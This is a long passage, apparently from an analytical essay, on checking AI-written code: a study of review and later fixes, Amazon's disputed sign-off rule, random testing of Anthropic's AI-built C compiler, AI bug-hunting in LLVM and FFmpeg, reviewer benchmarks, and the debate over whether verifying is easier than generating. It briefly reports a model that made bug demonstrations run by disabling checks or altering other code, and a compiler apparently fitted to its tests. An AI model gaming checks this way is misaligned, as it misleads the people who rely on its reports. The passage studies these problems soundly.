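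The direct estimate of the excess of fixes over features was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The reported p-value for the seven-day figure, 0.78, implies a margin of error of about two points, so the test rules out a large excess of quick fixes but not a small one.

The link between a pull request and a later fix is also imprecise. The data don't show which files each change touched, so a fix counts even if it repairs something unrelated. A fix by a different developer doesn't count.

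The length of the windows is the main limit on detecting latent defects. Suppose thinner review lets through ten extra defects per 100 pull requests, and these take five days on average to surface. If surfacing times are exponential and authors fix their defects immediately, about 7.5 of the ten lead to a fix within a week. Nearly half of all pull requests already have a fix in that week, so the measured share with a fix rises by only about four points. The test would probably still detect that increase.

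If the ten extra defects take three years on average to surface, only about 1.3% of them will appear within 14 days. That would raise the share of pull requests followed by a fix by at most 0.13 percentage points, far too little to detect. The result could therefore be the same whether the company's code is as good as before or is accumulating defects that take years to surface. Waiting longer would help, but most of the company's AI-labelled code was less than a year old when the study ended.

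The result also doesn't show that human review had been unnecessary. Xia and Miller found that developers on GitHub changed AI code relatively more often in projects that merged more pull requests without review. At this company, automated reviewers may have caught some of the mistakes that people would have found, depending on how good those reviewers are.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon, by contrast, reportedly moved towards more human review. Its retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a software deployment.

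The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the incidents in March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers, and listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. Roytburg writes that, according to the Financial Times, someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

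It is unclear whether this rule was new. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says these engineers "now require" approval. A copy of the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* says only "require", which could describe an existing practice.

Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The outages are therefore poor evidence about defects in AI-written code, and the rule may never have existed in the form the newspaper described.

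Other reports suggest that Amazon tightened its checks. In internal documents seen by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to Roytburg. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it, whether a person or an AI had written the code.

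It is unclear what happened after the 90 days. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for the software engineer role. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) described the outcome of an engineer's work as more important than the tools used. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) also reported an emphasis on results for customers over the amount of AI used. Neither source establishes whether any part of the company began or continued to require senior sign-off.

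### Can senior sign-off keep up?

Even if Amazon never adopted the rule, other companies might. The burden it creates depends on how much time senior engineers have for review. Suppose a senior engineer has six hours a week for reviewing, and junior colleagues submit 24 changes a week. That allows 15 minutes for each change. If AI doubles the number to 48, it allows only seven and a half. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the backlog grows by 24 changes a week, and after ten weeks it would take the senior engineer another ten weeks to clear.

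A company can add reviewers, but experienced ones take years to train. They may also have less time to review if they use AI to write more code themselves. At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised the output of senior engineers by about 42%, compared with 27% for those in the lowest grade, though the difference could be due to chance.

With 90% of pull requests labelled as AI-written, a rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes would cover almost everything that junior and mid-level engineers submit. It also depends on engineers reporting their use of AI, which they have less reason to do if it means waiting for approval.

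Choosing which changes to review by risk makes better use of a senior engineer's time. If six of the 48 changes affect payments or customer data, the senior engineer can spend an hour on each of them. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks and AI review with human approval that depends on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The team aims to reduce manual review without causing more faults in production.

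A person or program must judge each change's risk before the detailed review. This works when the danger is clear from the part of the system that the change affects, but less well when the change looks routine, such as a network request with no time limit in a minor tool that other programs later depend on. Six careful reviews a week also leave 42 changes that no senior engineer has read.

### Learning to find faults with AI help

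Any form of human review needs engineers who can find mistakes in code they did not write. Engineers have usually learned this partly by making and correcting their own mistakes, and with AI they may now get much less of that practice.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as processing one file while it waits for another. Half the participants had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

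The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one trial in a hundred. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to auditing code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

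Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
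| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so more curious people may have both asked for explanations and learned more. Still, the pattern suggests that AI harms learning less when people use it to understand the code as well as to produce it.

In other experiments, the effect also depended on how people used AI, although the overall results differed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant improved the scores of 211 participants on a later test without AI. Most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among participants who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222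 participants in total, AI help made people perform worse later without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Shen and Tamkin's trial can't show whether experienced engineers lose the ability to audit after years of relying on AI, because participants spent at most 35 minutes on the Trio tasks. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They lacked experience with Trio, just as any engineer lacks experience with an unfamiliar system. Their assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An agent that does the whole task leaves people even less to work out for themselves, and Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more.

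### How well people review code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers also need to use whatever skill they have. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

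People had written all the code before tools such as GitHub Copilot were available. The researchers planted several faults in each file, such as a wrong variable or function call, and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They swapped the labels between participants, so some people saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it. Any difference in attention therefore came from the label, not the code.

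Participants looked longer at labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. But the length of their eye movements, which indicates whether someone is reading closely or skimming, stayed about the same. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted faults people found, so the experiment shows that they paid extra attention but not that they detected more faults. The conditions were also generous, with up to ten minutes for each short file and no other work waiting. A label can direct attention to particular code only while most code is unlabeled.

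AI can also help the human reviewer. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* did not test this, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found more minor issues but did not find more of the serious ones. They also didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI comments shifted their attention, which is a disadvantage if the serious defect is somewhere else.

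A company could measure what share of bugs its reviewers catch by planting known bugs in some AI-written changes and removing them before release. If reviewers find 30 out of 50, their catch rate for bugs of that kind is probably between 46% and 72%. Managers would have the result within days and could see whether the rate falls as the workload grows, long before slow defects appear. The measured rate would be too high if the planted bugs were easier to spot than real ones, and it wouldn't cover kinds of mistake that nobody had thought to plant.

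## An AI-written C compiler under random testing

In early 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote a large program, a C compiler, without anyone reviewing each change. An outside researcher later found many of its defects without reading the code. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, and most operating systems are written in C.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in a shared codebase. They worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. Claude's C Compiler, or CCC, could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, as well as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. It passed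 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. For one small part of Linux on ordinary PCs, it still relied on GCC, a widely used human-written compiler.

### The tests that guided the agents

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests, because agents that work alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty. At first the agents worked through existing test suites, each choosing a different failing test. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

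Linux was harder to divide up because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini used GCC as an oracle. A script randomly chose most of the Linux files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with CCC. If the resulting system worked, CCC had probably compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the script recompiled some of CCC's files with GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then fix bugs in different files at the same time.

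These tests showed that CCC could build particular programs, but they did not show that it was correct in general. The project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, advises people not to use the compiler and warns that "none of it has been validated for correctness". A person wrote the paragraph containing these warnings, which also says that the documentation may contain false claims. Claude wrote the rest of the README, including a statement that PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its own regression tests when CCC compiles it.

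### Why miscompilations stay hidden

In a miscompilation, the compiler produces a program that runs but doesn't do what its source code specifies. Unlike a compiler crash, which the user notices at once, a miscompilation gives no warning. A programmer who rereads the source will find nothing wrong, because the compiler made the mistake when translating it.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a bug in a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux. When this version compiled a short function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, the compiled function returned true. The error occurred only when the program stored the two numbers in different formats, so most comparisons still worked.

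Building Linux tests a compiler on a lot of C code, but only on the combinations of features that Linux contains. Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites are inadequate for compilers because they contain too few unusual combinations. Even the share of a compiler's code that the tests run is a poor guide to how well they find bugs. When the researchers added random programs to the existing tests for GCC and LLVM, another major compiler system, that share barely changed, yet the random programs exposed bugs that the existing tests had missed.

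### Random programs and a second compiler

Csmith generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what such a program should print, so the tester compiles it with several compilers, runs each version and compares the results, a method called differential testing. If two versions print 7214 and a third prints 7198, the third compiler is probably at fault.

The method works only if the program has a single right answer. C doesn't define the result of many operations, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed variable can hold, so correct compilers may disagree about them. The version of the C standard that Yang and colleagues used has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. To avoid both, Csmith builds a program piece by piece and throws away any piece that its analysis finds unsafe. It also adds checks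 that run with the program, for example to prevent overflow. The finished program prints a checksum, a number calculated from its variables, so an error in one variable will usually change the output.

YARPGen, a later generator, calculates the value of each variable as it writes the program. If an operation would be undefined, it substitutes a similar safe one, such as multiplication for division by zero. It also varies the mix of operations and favours awkward numbers, such as those near the largest a variable can hold. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* that the generator has enough information to predict the correct output itself, but they chose differential testing because it makes failing programs easier to shorten.

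The random programs need shortening because they are too long for someone to search by eye. Csmith found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes. A reduction tool deletes or simplifies part of the program and checks whether the compilers still disagree. If they do, it keeps the change and tries another, until only a few lines remain.

Differential testing would miss an error that all the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson found such shared failures, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. CCC may not count as unrelated, however. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, judged that Claude had effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into another programming language. CCC could therefore have inherited an error from GCC, and both would then give the same wrong output. Comparing CCC with both older compilers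 reduces this risk, since the error would have to be in both to escape notice.

### Eleven repairs

In an early test posted on the project's GitHub page, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. When Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through 11 older releases of GCC, no release had an error rate above 0.05%.

CCC did much better on ordinary tests. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* describes small hand-written programs that test features such as recursion, function pointers and special floating-point values. When compiled with CCC, these programs mostly printed the same results as when compiled with GCC. A programmer who ran only these programs might have thought CCC was nearly free of miscompilations.

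John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group created both generators, ran CCC on YARPGen programs and reduced each miscompiled one to a short example (Regehr, 2026). Codex then had to fix the bug and add a test for it. Apart from the examples, Codex had only GCC and LLVM to compare against. After 11 fixes, one overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs and another of about 200,000 Csmith programs produced no miscompilations.

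One of the reduced examples divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, drops the remainder and prints the answer, which should be 1,119,164,001. The program stores the first number as an unsigned 32-bit value, which can range from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A signed 32-bit value can be negative but cannot exceed 2,147,483,647.

Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with multiplication. A common shortcut for dividing by 3 is to multiply by 1,431,655,766 and drop the last 32 binary digits, which divides by 2^32 and rounds down. The multiplier is slightly more than a third of 2^32, so the result before rounding is slightly too high. For numbers from 0 to 2,147,483,647, rounding down always removes the excess. Above that limit, about one answer in three is too high by 1. For 3,357,492,005, the shortcut gives 1,119,164,002 instead of 1,119,164,001.

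According to Codex's summary of one fix, CCC had a fast division method that was valid only for values in the signed range, but it also used the method on larger unsigned values. This is probably the bug in the example, although Regehr doesn't match examples to fixes and CCC's exact method may have been different. A program with this fault might correctly divide a count of the bytes it had sent for months, then get wrong results once the count passed 2.1 billion.

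According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size of a number or whether it could be negative. Regehr thought most were mistakes someone might make by writing a C compiler without reading the language standard closely. Random testing of established compilers mainly finds bugs in their optimisers, the parts that rewrite a program to make it faster. CCC does little optimisation, so it has fewer opportunities for such bugs.

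### What 200,000 clean tests establish

By the rule of three, 200,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the repaired compiler miscompiles at most about 1.5 in 100,000 programs of the kind the generator makes. This bound applies separately to YARPGen's programs and to Csmith's, and for both it is more than a thousand times lower than the failure rate in the first test.

Even programs of this kind could trigger rare bugs that the tests missed. Livinskii and colleagues found that bugs differ widely in how often they appear. One might affect 1% of test programs, another 0.01% and a third 0.0001%. Two hundred thousand tests would almost certainly expose the 0.01% bug, but would have about an 82% chance of missing the 0.0001% bug.

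For parts of C that the generators never produce, the clean runs give no bound at all. The main gaps, according to the papers that introduced the two tools, are:

| Feature of C | Csmith (2011) | YARPGen version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Yes | Very limited |
| Function calls | Yes | No |
| Recursion and function pointers | No | No |
| Text strings | No | No |
| Requesting memory while running | No | No |
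| Floating-point numbers | No | Very limited |

Nearly every large C program uses text strings and requests memory while running. CCC can build many such programs, so it handles these features to some extent, but the random tests can't measure how often it gets them wrong.

Neither generator produces programs in which several threads, or simultaneous lines of execution, change the same data. C programmers can mark a shared variable as "atomic" so that such changes don't interfere. According to the README, CCC accepts this marking but ignores it, so if two threads each add 1 to a counter at the same moment, the total might rise by only 1. The program could work for a long time before two additions coincided, and no number of Csmith runs would reveal the problem. The README documents this gap, but a similar undocumented one would be a latent defect.

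The generators also produce only valid programs, so they don't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found that CCC often fails to report errors that the C standard requires a compiler to flag, such as two conflicting declarations of the same name. Programmers rely on these error messages to find their mistakes, so CCC could let defects into other software even if it translates every valid program correctly.

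Whether a program compiled with CCC crashes can also depend on the processor. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article by Chips and Cheese with real measurements, reports that one standard benchmark compiled with CCC crashed every time on an Arm processor but sometimes finished on Intel and AMD processors.

A generator often stops finding bugs because it has reached its own limits. After Csmith had almost stopped finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many. YARPGen then found 83 more in GCC and 62 in LLVM. A later version of YARPGen concentrated on loops, and *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* reports another 122 bugs across several compilers. Regehr tested CCC with the first version of YARPGen, so running the newer one would be an obvious next step.

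### Whether CCC was fitted to its tests

The agents had worked towards a particular collection of tests, so their compiler might have been able to handle little else. Lattner, who built Clang, LLVM's C compiler, thought several design choices in CCC seemed to favour passing tests over general solutions. A list of reported bugs appeared to confirm that CCC would not work well beyond its test suite.

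Regehr also thought CCC might be specialised beyond repair, but concluded that it was not. For the parts of C that the generators cover, it was only 11 fixes away from appearing correct. The Csmith run is especially good evidence because Codex had worked only from YARPGen failures. If the fixes had merely patched those examples, many Csmith programs would probably still have failed. Lattner may still be right about features that neither generator covers.

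*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports a similar outcome for Axon, another AI-written compiler. A coding agent had developed Axon using a small set of benchmark programs. Most random inputs initially exposed a defect or led Axon to reject one of its own optimisations, a safe but wasteful response. After an agent made a few repairs, new random inputs caused neither problem. Rinard concluded that Axon's faults were isolated and found no sign that the coding agent had fitted the compiler to the benchmarks.

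Regehr did not try to understand the repaired code, and did not know whether Codex's fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work. The fixes may be clumsy, may make CCC harder to change later, or may have broken features that the random programs don't use. Human review might detect some of these problems, but someone would have to study a large compiler that no person had designed in detail.

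### An oracle and cheap repetition

This form of checking needs an oracle. GCC and LLVM filled that role here because they implement the same language and decades of use have exposed many of their bugs. *GapForge* (2026), which tested them with a new kind of program generator, found one miscompilation in GCC and three in LLVM, and AI-assisted searches are finding more. But an oracle with rare errors is still useful, since a tester can investigate each disagreement.

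The test programs can cause false alarms. In one case, the reduction tool gave Regehr a program with undefined behaviour, for which correct compilers can produce different results. Codex tried to "fix" CCC anyway and made a serious mistake, but Regehr noticed and discarded the change. The method still needed some human judgement, even though nobody had to read the compiler's code.

Tests must also be easy to repeat. Regehr could run 200,000 in a night because each took little computing time and no person had to judge the result. At an hour per test on a single machine, the same run would take about 23 years. Compiler tests are easy enough to repeat that RISE, a software project for RISC-V processors, runs Csmith and YARPGen continuously against GCC as developers change the compiler.

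Most new programs have no equivalent of GCC to compare against. A company that asks AI for a new pricing system could have a second AI write another version for comparison, but both might misread an unclear specification in the same way. A translation of an existing program is easier to check, because testers can compare its output with the original's. Antipov (October 2026) reported in *$24 047 за две недели. Claude переписал компилятор TypeScript на Rust* that Claude had rewritten the compiler for TypeScript, a language widely used for websites, in two weeks for $24,047. Testers can run both compilers on as many programs as they like, but the comparison won't reveal mistakes that Claude copied from the original.

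## AI models as reviewers, and the search for hidden bugs in LLVM

One afternoon in May 2026, a compiler engineer spent more than $10,000 on AI agents to look for bugs in LLVM, one of the two established compilers that served as oracles for CCC. Lebar (2026) reports in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* that the agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many miscompilations. LLVM is more than twenty years old, and the Rust compiler and AMD's compiler for graphics processors rely on it. Any bugs that were real had escaped LLVM's reviewers and tests.

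### From random testing to reading the code

Lebar had started with random testing. In January 2026 he and Codex wrote a program generator for one part of LLVM and found five bugs in a few weeks of work. In mid-May he tried the same method on ptxas, Nvidia's closed-source compiler for its graphics processors. He expected to find a handful of bugs in a few weeks. After three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later he had about 80, although some probably trigger the same bug.

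Lebar attributed the difference to newer models, since GPT-5.5 had replaced GPT-5.2. The AI wrote the new generator, and he never read any of it. The AI also chose which instructions to combine and shortened each failing program, which sometimes took an hour or more. After every discovery, it changed the generator so that the same bug would not keep turning up. These changes are unavoidable with ptxas because outsiders can't fix its bugs.

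When random testing began finding bugs more slowly, Lebar asked Claude to run 50 agents at a time to look for bugs in LLVM's source code. The agents reported a bug about every four minutes in the code for AMD's graphics processors, while random tests by then took hours to find one. In the code for ordinary PC processors, the agents reported almost two bugs a minute.

When an agent reports a bug after only reading the code, the report is an opinion until someone finds a valid program that the compiler gets wrong. Lebar found that the agents were sometimes wrong and that their bugs were less serious on average. When he wrote, he had examined only about 30 reports, or a fifth of those for PC processors, and he gave no false-alarm rate. Nobody therefore knows how many of the hundreds of reported bugs are real.

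One of the 30 bugs was frightening because it could make LLVM split an atomic write to memory, which other threads must see all at once, into two ordinary writes. A thread that reads the value between the two writes gets half of the old number and half of the new one. Lebar estimated that such code would work 99% of the time and corrupt data the other 1%. The bug would have been very hard to find by random testing.

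Random testing cost about $1,000 for a few days at Claude Opus 4.7's ordinary prices, while a few hours of reading cost more than $10,000. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 the day after Lebar published. In his first experiments, the new model and a new mode of Claude Code were much better at discarding trivial bugs, and each bug of medium or high severity cost perhaps a fifth as much to find, though he attached very large error bars to that figure.

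### Re-audit of old software

A re-audit is a new examination of a released artifact, using better tools than were available at delivery. It can uncover defects that nobody could reasonably have found at the time.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use. FFmpeg divides each video frame into blocks and groups them into numbered slices. A table records which slice each block belongs to, with 65,535 meaning "no slice". Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, and FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of slice 65,535, writes outside its own memory and crashes.

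The underlying mistake dates from 2003. It became dangerous in 2010, when someone reorganised the code, and for the next 16 years neither human reviewers nor heavy random testing exposed it. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical. A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was more serious because it let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

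Trials at Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, come closer to a controlled test of whether newer models find more errors. A design document for Monad had contained an error that could let the network accept a transaction from someone unable to pay its fee. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the error when it reviewed the faulty document in March 2026, but Opus 4.8 found it in June. This is only one document, however, and Category Labs notes that the newer model's training data may have included earlier discussions of the error.

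A newer model may also miss a serious bug. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic code, describes searching OpenVM with two successive generations of Claude and Codex. OpenVM is software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Neither generation found anything exploitable. The firm then ran its own auditing agent, which compares code with the academic literature on known attacks. After more than nine and a half hours, the agent reported a missing check that let a dishonest user pass off false cryptographic claims as true. The maintainers rated the bug critical. The two earlier re-audits were therefore poor evidence that OpenVM was sound.

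Re-auditing finds defects sooner in everything already in service, whether people or AI designed it. As in the first section's invented example, finding defects sooner can offset a large rise in the number that get through. But somebody has to keep the source code, pay for the search and repair the defects it finds. Lebar could apply AMD's fixes at once, and could have written his own, because LLVM is open source, while users of ptxas have to wait for Nvidia to fix it.

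### The queue for human validation

Anthropic asks a further AI agent to confirm that each bug is real and interesting. Outside security firms then reproduce many of the findings and write reports for the people who maintain the software. On 2 November 2026, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its searches of open-source projects:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
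| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. The reports to maintainers include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without this review, sometimes at a project's request.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, so few were false alarms. But they count a bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Maintainers also rate the findings as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger in September. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, and maintainers 51.3%. At that time the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn.

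Anthropic's own reviewers agreed with Claude's severity ratings more often at first than they did later. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors gave exactly the same severity as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

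zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports a similar problem with seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. The AI rated four of them higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. One bug made CIRCL round off very large numbers while it was splitting a secret key among several people, so that some received useless shares. The AI called it critical. Cloudflare called it low because the conditions for it are unlikely in practice. How much a flaw matters depends on how people use the software, and the code alone may not reveal that.

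zkSecurity tried to reduce the human work by having the model produce a working demonstration of each bug. The demonstrations ran, but often only because the model had disabled checks or altered other parts of the program. Sorting them out took longer than judging the original reports. The firm has scanned more than 200 cryptography projects and has over a thousand candidates, which its experts must check before reporting any of them.

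### AI review before release

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to train a model to catch defects in code before delivery. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in review. OpenAI used these examples to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred AI-written critiques to those by human contractors in 63% of cases. The AI also invented problems, and did so more often alone than when working with a person.

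False alarms are still the main weakness in some kinds of review. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models a specification and a short piece of chip design code, and asked whether the code met the specification. The models could not run it. The benchmark has 114 correct modules and 114 buggy ones, most of the latter being real mistakes by AI code generators. Six of the 12 models show the range of results:

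| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Half the modules in this test are buggy, but the proportion may be far lower in real work. Suppose 20 modules in 1,000 are buggy. A reviewer with Claude Haiku 5.5's error rates would flag 19 of the 20, along with 18 of the 980 correct modules, so about half of its alarms would be false. A reviewer with GPT-5.4's rates would also flag 19 buggy modules, but along with 283 correct ones, so 94% of its alarms would be false. Engineers will probably stop reading alarms that are so often false, and the low miss rate will then be of little use.

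Mahmud also compared real bugs with artificial ones in the same 42 designs. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, which were made by changing a single operator. The miss rate for artificial bugs was therefore about a third of the rate for real ones, so companies that test their reviewers by planting bugs could underestimate how many real bugs they miss.

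AI reviewers do much worse on changes to large programs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a defect that somebody later reported and fixed. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found the known defect in about a third of cases. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found it in 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. Someone who judged it only by the usefulness of its comments would greatly overestimate how well it guards against defects.

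These defects were latent in the sense used here, because the projects had merged all of them. Catching a third of the defects that existing checks missed would be a large improvement, but the share of all latent defects caught would be lower, because an AI filter had already removed those it classified as impossible to detect from the code change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead used issues that human reviewers had raised, and several AI reviewers found about 40% of them. Both benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced, and current ones may do better.

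The gap between chip modules and pull requests probably has several causes. Mahmud's modules are short and come with a full specification, and a model only has to return a verdict. In a pull request, the model has to identify the defect itself, which may depend on code elsewhere and on what the developers intended.

### Bugs that a frontier model missed

A precise specification also helped Category Labs find a mistake in the design of the Monad blockchain. Monad settles the order of transactions before executing them, so it has to ensure that each sender will still be able to pay the fee. It does this by reserving part of every account's balance. In the original design, a check at the end of each transaction protected only the sender's reserve. But Bob's transaction could trigger a program that emptied Alice's account, and Alice's next transaction would then fail. Category Labs found the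 mistake while trying to formally verify the design. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, reviewed the same design document and missed it, but found a different and perhaps subtler error.

Formal verification of the C++ code exposed another defect. The program stored two 32-byte values side by side and read both through a reference to the first. The second value was where the programmer expected, but C++ forbids reaching it this way, and a compiler may assume that no program does so. Category Labs wrote a small program with a similar mistake, and GCC compiled it without warning into code that returned 123 when the value in memory was 0. Such code could work for years and then fail after a compiler upgrade. Opus 4.8 missed the defect even when prompted to look for this specific class of mistake.

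Neither reading the code nor proof caught a third defect before it crashed a computer on Monad's test network. In later trials, Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find it in the code. When Category Labs gave the model a formal specification of the faulty function and asked for a case that violated it, the model found the defect on the second prompt. Category Labs now asks models for such counterexamples before it attempts a proof. These are a few bugs in one company's software, so they can't show how often a specification helps.

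### Is checking easier than making?

In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Much of the hope for AI review rests on this argument. Someone who could never build a phone can still tell which of two phones takes better photographs. If the same is true of programs and machines, people can supervise designers more capable than themselves.

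John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected the same year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. In his counterexample, from the theory of computing, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. Wentworth wrote that the usual intuition that checking is easier comes from problems chosen because their solutions are easy to check, such as equations and passwords.

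He had also given the everyday example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it high ratings. They could easily understand the flaw if someone explained it, but until then they don't know what to look for.

Both positions fit part of the evidence on software. Once someone has reduced a compiler bug to a division that gives the wrong answer, anybody with a calculator can confirm it, which is far easier than writing a compiler. No similar check can show that a compiler has no bugs left, because the reviewer would have to rule out every possible flaw, including kinds nobody has thought of. Leike's argument is therefore much stronger for individual bug reports than for approving a whole artifact.

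Someone who agrees with Leike could reply that reviewers can accept only designs in a form that is easy to check, such as programs with machine-checked proofs. This answers Wentworth's example about programs that stop, since reviewers can require the designer to prove that the program stops. It doesn't help the buyer of the air conditioner, who didn't consider the air coming in through the gaps when deciding what makes a good machine.

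### Debate between AI systems

If reviewers don't know what to look for, another AI could tell them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, with training that rewards whichever system convinces the judge. In a debate about an engineering design, one system would defend the design and the other would look for flaws.

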